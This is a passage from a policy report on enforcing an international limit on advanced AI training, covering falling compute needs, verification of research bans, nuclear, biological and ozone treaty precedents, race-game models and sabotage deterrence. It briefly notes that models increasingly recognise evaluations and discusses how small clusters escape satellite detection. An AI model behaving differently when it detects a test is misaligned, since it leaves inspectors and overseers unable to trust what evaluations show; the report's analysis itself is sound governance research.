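Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellites would be enough to enforce that limit today, because any site small enough to escape detection would take about eight years or more to exceed it. But the limit would permit a run twice as large as any known in mid-2026, so it would be a poor safeguard if the next generation of models might count as advanced AI. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves a much wider margin of safety, but a site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month without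 satellites detecting the site. An authority enforcing the lower limit would have to rely on registers, inspections and informants.

### How quickly the task gets harder

The compute needed for a given ability also keeps falling. If it falls threefold each year, as MIRI's draft assumes, a task that takes 100,000 chips today will take 10,000 in about 2.1 years (3^2.1 ≈ 10). A site with 10,000 chips is at the limit of what satellites can reliably find.

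Threefold is near the low end of current estimates. Bengio and colleagues give a range of twofold to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* probably gives the best current estimate. It surveys the evidence and tries to include every stage of training. Its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows how long it would take before a task that needs 100,000 chips today could be done with fewer, if chip performance and training time stay the same.

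| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10,000 chips are enough | Years until 1,000 are enough | Years until 16 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 | 6.6 | 12.6 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 50× | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

On the best estimate, a forbidden project that satellites would easily find today could be near the limit of what they can detect a year from now. Better chips shorten that time further because each one does more computation with the same electricity.

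These rates may not apply to small sites. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In its experiments, replacing an older type of network with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total saving exceeds a factor of 20,000. If most progress is like this, someone with only a few chips gains much less from it than the frontier companies do. But the largest experiment used 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

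Better data may also explain much of the progress, which is less reassuring. A small model learns much faster when trained on a large model's output than on ordinary text. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took only 3% of the compute used to train the larger model. If a treaty left today's frontier models in use, people with small clusters could keep training models on their output.

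Finished models are a further problem. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a small cluster. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training normally produces many copies, and nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. If a dangerous model already existed, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters indefinitely. Barnett therefore argues that governments should act before anyone trains such a model.

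### Why research is harder to watch than chips

Research lowers the compute needed for training, so MIRI's draft restricts research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that others were obeying such restrictions. A research idea can begin in a notebook, and testing it often takes very little hardware. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s can do that much computation in less than four days, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

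Some features of AI research make it easier to police. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, and larger numbers of chips are easier to detect. Few people can do this work, so a government that hired many of the best for a secret project might attract attention.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms, five of which are supporting measures rather than verification in the usual sense. They fall into four groups:

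- Eight are aimed at secret projects. They include rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, international search warrants and sting operations.
- Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies. These organisations might accept resident auditors, register research plans in advance, or let an AI system review their code and report only possible violations.
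- Five check what declared chips are doing, for example by looking for forbidden research in requests to AI models.
- Three try to keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading, or prevent anyone from building models that can do AI research.

Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies seem the most promising ways to detect secret projects, and neither depends on new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering asylum to informants and their families.

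Reviewing the training code run on declared chips could indirectly catch secret research. A group that invented a better training method on a small hidden cluster would need far more chips to use it on a large scale, and most large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors, or software acting for them, could read the code submitted for each large run and ask where any unfamiliar method came from. The group could still use its method on its own hidden chips, but it would have trouble using it on anyone else's.

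Other mechanisms depend on knowledge that nobody has. Inspectors could test new models for unexplained improvements, but models increasingly recognise tests. They could require organisations to register research plans, but it's often impossible to predict what a project will discover. Work on making models cheaper to run or easier to understand, for example, might also help someone train a more capable one. AI inspectors would therefore often have to judge what an idea might lead to, rather than measure a physical property as nuclear inspectors do with uranium enrichment.

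Automating AI research will make secret projects harder to detect. A secret project today needs skilled people, who can resign, defect or talk. Once AI systems can do most AI research, such a project will need mainly chips and a copy of a suitable model. Scher recommends preventing such models from being built, perhaps by limiting code to 5% of the training data. The leading companies already use AI for a large share of their research, so it may be almost too late for this. However, closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than closely monitoring people, at least where inspectors know which chips the systems are using.

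A treaty that froze the number of chips might not stop AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. In 49% of the simulations, AI systems improved AI research fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, and a shortage of it could slow the process considerably. The biggest uncertainty in the results is how quickly efficiency improves.

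Imperfect enforcement could still slow research a great deal. Most people and companies obey the law, and investors would avoid a field whose researchers might go to prison. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

Researchers often duplicate one another's work, so cutting research effort to 10% would probably reduce progress by less than nine-tenths. If progress were proportional to effort, a tenfold fall in compute needs that used to take one year would take ten after such a cut. If, for illustration, progress instead depended on the square root of effort, the same fall would take about three years after a cut to 10%, and ten years after a cut to 1%.

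### Whether the risk of getting caught is enough

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, if they had the political will. Optimists can add that inspectors could deter cheating without finding every hidden site, as long as they made it a bad bet. Suppose a government expects to gain G if it cheats successfully and lose L if it is caught, and the chance of getting caught is q. Cheating is a bad bet if q × L is greater than (1 − q) × G. The loss must therefore be more than a ninth of the gain if the chance of detection is 90%, and more than about 2.3 times the gain if it is 30%.

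A high chance of detecting large projects is realistic because so many people know about them. For illustration, if each of 500 people on a secret project had an independent 0.5% chance per year of reporting it, the annual chance that at least one would do so would be about 92%. With 50 people, it would be about 22%. Fear and loyalty can make the individual chances much lower, and large programmes sometimes stay hidden, as the Soviet Union's biological weapons work did for years. Forbidden projects will also need fewer people as compute needs fall and AI takes over more of the research.

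Deterrence is weakest against a government that thinks advanced AI would let it dominate its rivals, or that expects a rival to build it first. Such a government might accept a 70% chance of getting caught. Others also have to detect a violation early enough to respond, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 chips would take only three days. Deterrence can therefore make violations rare, but it can't guarantee that none succeed.

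Optimists also reply that governments can track all new chips from now on, even if they never find every old one. Barnett recommends requiring chips to have location features that owners cannot turn off, keeping the supply chain concentrated, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These steps would not require anyone to stop developing AI yet. If the world's stock of compute tripled in each of the next two years, a million untracked H100-equivalents would shrink from about 5% of the total in 2025 to about 0.5% two years later.

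Tracking new chips now would make the untracked ones a shrinking share of the total, which is a good reason to start, but it wouldn't reduce what the untracked chips can do. They will wear out, probably over several years. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls tenfold every year, 10,000 old chips will be able to do in 2028 what would take a million today. If restrictions on research slow that to tenfold every ten years, most of the old chips will probably fail before 10,000 of them are enough.

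## What earlier controls on dangerous technologies achieved

Governments have tried to control dangerous technologies before, sometimes with inspectors who could not see everything and sometimes with no international inspectors at all. The results ranged from complete failure to near-elimination of the banned products, so an agreement can work even when detection is imperfect.

### The Baruch Plan

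The closest precedent for a global authority over AI is an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. It began as a report by a government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, written mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Only the United States had the bomb at the time. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the report assumed inspections alone would not be enough. A UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would therefore own the world's uranium and thorium and have a monopoly on every nuclear activity with a military use. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

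The authority would also do its own research. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the reason given in the report was that an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which supposedly could not be used in a bomb. The plan relied partly on this safeguard, but such fuel later proved technically impossible.

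Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June 1946, made it harsher. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

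The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, and the plan went no further, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

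Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Whichever steps came first, one side would have gained an early advantage. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans could also have shown them what to bomb. Methods for checking a data centre without reading its data are meant to avoid this trade-off. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they worried little about an arms race.

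The argument about the veto mattered less than either side thought, because the only real sanction against a great power was war. Several American generals favoured a preventive war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten one.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires less of the great powers than of its other members. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons if they promised to pursue disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire any, and in return they could share in peaceful nuclear technology.

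The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* reports that the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on a nuclear non-proliferation treaty in December 1961, and that the United States and the Soviet Union introduced identical drafts in August 1967. The treaty came into force in 1970, more than eight years after the Assembly's resolution, and now has 191 members. It succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed partly because both superpowers already had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop other countries from getting them.

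The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks compliance but does not own uranium, whereas Baruch's authority would have owned it. Summerscales notes that by the 1950s prospectors had found far more ore than expected, so controlling the mines was no longer practical. Falling compute needs could weaken controls on AI chips in much the same way.

IAEA inspectors compare a country's records with the material in its plants, and use seals, cameras and samples to detect whether any has been diverted. For decades they looked mainly at sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The European Union's *Board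 of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026), a statement on the results for 2025, reports that for 75 states the IAEA could give its fullest assurance, which is that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. It was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted the protocol.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nye (2024) counts only nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit, although American and Soviet alliances also gave many countries less reason to build a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, an American official had foreseen in 1968 that a member could legally come close to having a bomb, then leave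 and quickly finish building it. An AI treaty that let its members accumulate chips would have the same weakness.

Iran, the hardest current case, has not let inspectors return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remains unaccounted for (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan but never opened it to inspectors (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Governments know how much uranium to look for because the IAEA measured it before the war, but the IAEA cannot enter a site without Iran's consent.

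The treaty's members are also finding it harder to agree. In May 2026 their review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, mainly because of a dispute between Iran and the United States. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The treaty still binds its members, but after 56 years the five have not fulfilled their disarmament obligations under it.

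### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain proposed a draft ban on biological weapons in 1969. The resulting convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents except for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. It has no inspectors, but a country that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any investigation of itself.

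The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it was inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

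Negotiators later spent more than six years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories at risk. AI companies could raise both objections to inspections of their own work. The convention has still helped make biological weapons disreputable, and no government now admits to having them. But for almost two decades it restrained the countries that obeyed it while the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

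### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, after about nine months of formal negotiations, and it came into force in 1989.

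The Montreal Protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. As substitutes improved, governments tightened it into a near-total ban, with a deadline of 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for poorer ones. Rich countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones convert their factories, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined. Governments report their own production and trade, and scientists independently measure the gases in the air.

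The world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol originally aimed to eliminate, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, which was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before, or roughly 2% of the world's CFC-11 emissions at their peak in the 1980s. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Detection took more than five years, but the delay did little lasting damage because the ozone layer responds to the total amount of gas that accumulates over decades.

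### How AI compares

The table compares these technologies with AI on five features that affect how easy they are to control.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Large plants, radioactive material and detectable tests | Poor, since a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant | Hidden factories, but measurable gas in the air | Good for large data centres, poor for small clusters, research and copied weights |
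| Capable actors | One state in 1946, dozens of potential ones today | Many states and perhaps some small groups | A limited number of chemical producers | A few companies and states now, probably more as compute needs fall |
| Commercial value | High for electricity, none for the weapons | High for medicine, none for the weapons | Moderate | Very high, often from the same systems that a rule would restrict |
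| Substitutes | Conventional forces or a nuclear-armed ally | Conventional or nuclear weapons | Other chemicals at a reasonable cost | Narrower AI for some tasks, nothing comparable for others |
| Harm from one breach | Up to the destruction of cities | Up to a pandemic | A slight delay in the recovery of the ozone layer | Possibly permanent loss of control |

AI compares well with the earlier technologies in how few actors can develop it, at least for now. Belfield expects that regulators of frontier training could focus on five to ten very large companies, as long as progress depends on huge amounts of compute. AI's commercial value is a greater obstacle to control. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements. An AI company that gave up advanced AI would have no equally valuable product to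 sell instead.

Hiding a small AI project seems more like hiding a biological weapons programme than a nuclear one. The project can be run in ordinary-looking buildings, using equipment with many legitimate uses, and without any event as revealing as a nuclear test.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They generally agree that AI and nuclear technology both have civilian and military uses, matter greatly to national power and could do harm on a global scale. Several also compare advanced chips to the uranium and plutonium in bombs, because both are physical inputs that an authority can track.

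The works also find important differences between AI and nuclear technology. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, AI changes faster, and private companies rather than states lead its development. No event comparable to Hiroshima has persuaded governments that the danger is real. Chips do not give off radiation, and nothing in the nuclear field corresponds to publishing a model's weights. Mauricio Baker's study is more optimistic. It argues that verifying compliance with an AI treaty could become no harder than the nuclear verification governments have already managed, if they concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early.

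Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference between nuclear weapons and AI, which may matter more than verification. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, additional nuclear weapons bring it little advantage, so rivals can accept limits without falling dangerously behind. AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops bringing much advantage, so a country with a slight lead may expect it to keep growing, and its rivals may fear that it will.

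Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because the comparison can show that a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI. There are also very few historical cases. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear period is in some ways a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

### Two readings of the record

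Optimists have a good argument, because rivals have accepted inspections that once seemed unthinkable. Stalin would not tolerate foreign inspectors, and his successors resisted them for decades. Yet in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. Satellites and other remote instruments had helped by letting each side learn a good deal about the other without entering its territory. An AI agreement could develop similarly, with remote monitoring first and inspectors later.

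Pessimists can reply that none of the four regimes stopped a determined major power. The Soviet Union built the bomb while it discussed the Baruch Plan, and it made biological weapons after promising not to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted the five strongest nuclear states from its main prohibition. The Montreal Protocol never faced this test, because no major power badly wanted to keep making CFCs. Even the missile treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

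Both readings are accurate. Intrusive inspection worked when the governments had already decided they could do without the weapons. It gave each side confidence that the other was complying, but it did not make them willing to reach an agreement. It also came 41 years after the Baruch Plan, and the rivals had built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons in the meantime.

### How many breaches are too many

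People reasonably call the Non-Proliferation Treaty a success because having nine nuclear-armed states is better than having 25. The Montreal Protocol also succeeded by that standard, even though some factories cheated for years. A guarantee of full human control over advanced AI might have to meet a much stricter standard, because one uncontrolled system could do irreversible damage.

Suppose that ten actors can build a forbidden system, and that each has a 1% chance per year of doing so successfully. These numbers are invented, but 1% would be a respectable record for most kinds of law enforcement. If the chances are independent, the probability that nobody succeeds in ten years is

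0.99^(10 × 10) = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

A breach is therefore more likely than not, even though each actor complies 99% of the time. The table shows the chance of ten years without a breach under other assumptions.

| Capable actors | 1% a year each | 0.1% a year each | 0.01% a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |

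Reducing the number of actors able to build a dangerous system from ten to two lowers the overall risk about as much as cutting each actor's chance of success to a fifth. This is the argument for controlling chips tightly, since fewer actors could then build such a system. If cheaper training raised the number from ten to fifty, the authority would have to cut each actor's chance to a fifth to keep the overall risk the same.

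The nuclear record looks much better than a breach rate of 1% a year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's non-nuclear members have very roughly 8,000 years of membership between them, and only North Korea has joined and later built a bomb. At that rate, ten actors would have about a 99% chance of avoiding a breach for ten years. But most members never seriously wanted a bomb, so the average is a poor guide to how a few powerful, highly motivated actors would behave. The Soviet Union, one of the two superpowers that signed the Biological Weapons Convention, broke it on a huge scale.

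The result also depends on whether breaches are independent. Suppose all ten actors use the same monitoring equipment, and a flaw in it means that in any given year either all of them cheat or none do. If each still has a 1% chance of cheating per year, the chance of ten years without a breach rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, but any failure would produce ten uncontrolled systems at once. If no two actors ever cheated in the same year, the chance of ten years without a breach would be about 35%, slightly lower than if breaches were independent.

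Rivalry can also raise each actor's yearly chance of cheating, because an actor that suspects the others of cheating has more reason to cheat, even if it is wrong. If mistrust raised that chance from 1% to 3% after the first five years, the probability of getting through all ten years without a breach would fall from 37% to about 13%.

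## Whether rival states would agree in time and enforce the rules

A state has the most reason to cheat or attack when it expects a rival to get advanced AI first. In 2022 Belfield called this the rival AI deployment problem, in which a government fears for its own interests or values and has convincing evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The government can acquiesce, seek an agreement before deployment, or threaten coercion. Belfield argues that an agreement is the least bad choice.

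Acquiescence avoids a war, but it leaves one government to decide how carefully to test the system and what to use it for. Small countries may have no alternative. Great powers usually resist, and Belfield cites the political scientist Graham Allison's finding that 12 of 16 historical challenges to a leading power ended in war. But Britain gave way to the United States peacefully, and the United States let the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb when it could have attacked first. A single state can try coercion, but it tends to delay a determined rival rather than stop it, and each failure tempts the state to try something more violent.

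The agreement Belfield has in mind would have two main clauses. The first would forbid deploying a system until it was provably aligned. Almost every government could accept this, since hardly anyone wants a system that nobody controls. But nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is aligned, so the clause would in practice ban deployment for an unknown length of time. The ban would also cover starting a training run that is likely to produce advanced AI, which Belfield counts as deployment.

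The second clause would settle the system's purpose. Governments could easily agree on curing diseases. Physics research is harder to agree on, because it could lead to new weapons as well as new sources of energy. Even preventing global catastrophes could be contentious, since it might involve other countries' nuclear forces.

Each side would also have to believe the other's promises, a difficulty known as the credible commitment problem. Inspections help, and Belfield suggests giving each state a key that could stop the other's largest training runs. But a government can keep its promises for years and then change its mind. In 2018 the United States left its nuclear agreement with Iran, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. An American president would also need the power to make private companies stop, which no current AI law provides. Belfield leaves open whether anyone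 can solve the commitment problem.

The argument assumes four things: advanced AI arrives suddenly as a single system, states rather than companies are in charge, some states see a rival's deployment as a threat, and those states know how far the rival has got. Belfield chose the first two partly to make the conflict clearer, and expects more gradual progress. Those two assumptions fit 2026 rather badly, since several companies are closely matched and improve their models every few months. The third fits well, but the fourth is doubtful because even Anthropic's evaluators are unsure how fast its research is accelerating, and a foreign intelligence agency sees far less.

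### When holding back is rational

Two states, A and B, can each race to build advanced AI or hold back. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 and losing is worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If both hold back, they share the benefits of safer technology, worth 6 to each. An uncontrolled system would be worth −20 to each state, whoever built it.

The table gives the average result for each state, with A's first. In the middle column both states think the race is safe. In the last column both think any race has a 20% chance of producing an uncontrolled system.

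| What they do | Both think winning is safe | Both expect a 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| A races, B holds back | 10, 0 | 4, −4 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 10 | −4, 4 |
| Both race | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |

If both states think winning is safe, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Each then gets a payoff of 5, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone cannot solve it, because each state gains 4 by breaking the promise while the other keeps it. Only a penalty or a high chance of failure can make holding back worthwhile.

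With a 20% chance of disaster, each state does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 6 and racing yields 4; if the rival races, racing yields 0 and holding back yields −4. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one the states reach depends on trust. Holding back is the better choice for a state that is more than 67% confident that its rival will do the same. If the chance of disaster were 40%, that threshold would fall to 27%. Inspections can therefore make an agreement work even when they leave considerable doubt, if both governments take the danger seriously.

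One worried government is not enough to prevent a race. If government A thinks the race is safe, it races whatever government B does. B then races too, even though it expects a 20% chance of disaster, because it faces the risk either way and racing gives it some chance of winning. In this model, persuading the less worried government does more good than further persuading the more worried one.

The danger may also depend on how many states race. In the model of competing companies, a close race makes the leading company cut its precautions. Suppose one state racing alone has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but two racing together have a 40% chance. A state whose rival is racing then gets −5 by joining and −4 by staying out, so neither state races, even without an agreement. This is the most hopeful version, but it requires political leaders to believe that losing to a rival is better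 than adding to the danger, and few of them talk that way.

### Sanctions and chips

States can change these payoffs by penalizing violations. Banks can refuse to handle a violator's money, exporters can refuse to sell to it, and cloud companies can cut off its access to computing. Belfield notes that three American companies have at least 60% of the world's cloud market, so the United States could cut off that access largely by itself. Sanctions helped bring Iran to the nuclear agreement that the United States later left. Sanctions work less well against rich and powerful states, which can trade with allies or retaliate, and the richest and most powerful states are the most able to build advanced AI.

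Chip controls are a more specific penalty because they limit what the violator can build as well as what it can buy. At the moment, they are mainly an American measure against China. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the two presidents met in November.

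Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining export controls. The American think tank IFP recommends stricter controls to give the United States more time and bargaining power. The argument is reasonable, since a country that expects to lose a race has more reason to agree to end it.

But a big lead can make the leader less willing to agree. Suppose that chip controls raised the American chance of winning from 50% to 80%. If both governments thought racing was safe, it would be worth 8 to the United States and 2 to China, so only China would prefer an agreement worth 6 to each. The United States would prefer the agreement only if it thought the chance of disaster was above about 7%. Chip controls are therefore most likely to lead to an agreement when the country imposing them is worried about losing control of its own systems. China may also see them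 as an attempt to keep it permanently behind, and invest more in making its own chips.

### Sabotage and the threat of force

A state that cannot persuade or bankrupt its rival might try to damage the rival's machines. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, delaying Iran's nuclear programme but not ending it. Bombing is more thorough, but in Iran it also left inspectors unable to account for the enriched uranium. Neither method has stopped a nuclear-armed great power from developing a technology it wanted.

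Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang nonetheless proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such threats could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and eventually bomb data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt.

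Hendrycks and colleagues think this is roughly the situation already, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to defend. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting rivals see enough to avoid attacking by mistake. They also propose keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

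In the payoff table, a state that thinks winning is safe gets 10 by racing alone and 6 by holding back. If rivals had more than a 40% chance of permanently stopping its project, the expected payoff from racing would fall below 6 and the state would hold back, even if it suffered no other penalty. Unlike trust and scientific evidence, deterrence could restrain a government that did not fear losing control of AI.

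The main objections to MAIM concern timing and visibility. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM requires states to act before a rival succeeds. David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, argued in 2025 that MAIM's red line, roughly the point at which AI takes over AI research, is too unclear, and that it might be too late to respond once a rival crosses it. Companies are now crossing it gradually. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected, also in 2025, that states cannot observe one another's progress well enough. They might miss a breakthrough that needs little hardware, or attack a harmless project that looks threatening.

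RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that sabotage would work reliably and warned that it could start the kind of war it was meant to prevent. A government can spread its work over many sites, keep copies of its models, and repair the damage. If sabotage delays a project by six months, the rival has to sabotage it again, and the target learns to defend itself better each time. The threat of sabotage also gives a government close to success a reason to hurry and hide its work.

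Defenders of MAIM can reply that deterrence does not require certainty that an attack would succeed. Very large data centres are visible from space, and a leader who stands to lose one may well hesitate. This is plausible while the most advanced projects need hundreds of thousands of chips, but it will become less so as the compute needed falls. MAIM also does nothing to make AI systems obey their developers, so at best it delays these projects and gives researchers more time to learn how to control them.

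### States that stay outside a treaty

MIRI's draft treaty includes many of the same threats, but as penalties for breaking a common rule. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects some countries to stay out and lists several ways they could undermine the treaty. They could build superintelligence themselves, hire researchers whose work the members had banned, or host secret projects for members. Their companies, free of safety costs, could undercut companies in member countries, which would then lobby their governments to leave. Monitoring outsiders also costs money, and the fewest countries share that cost at the beginning.

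The team proposes making membership profitable. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost. Members would deny outsiders advanced chips and could also ban imports of their AI services. The research ban would apply to members' citizens even when they are abroad, so those who left to do forbidden work could face arrest at home.

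If a country still moved towards superintelligence, treaty members would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. A state that withdrew would face the same measures if it later pursued superintelligence.

This could work against a country with few chips of its own. The team argues that if the United States, China and their close allies joined, nobody else could realistically make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. It concedes that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel out this advantage, but expects that to take many years.

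The scheme is much weaker against the two leading states, the United States and China. The coalition could not deny chips to the United States, which designs most of them, and China already makes some of its own. Seizing hardware in either country would be an act of war against a nuclear power. The agreement between the two therefore depends mainly on both wanting it to hold, a condition the Baruch Plan did not meet.

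### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to begin talks between their governments. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described these as the first American dialogue with China on AI under the Trump administration. The talks were reportedly planned for about four months after the summit, a long time at the pace METR measured at Anthropic.

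After Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). It listed a regular AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

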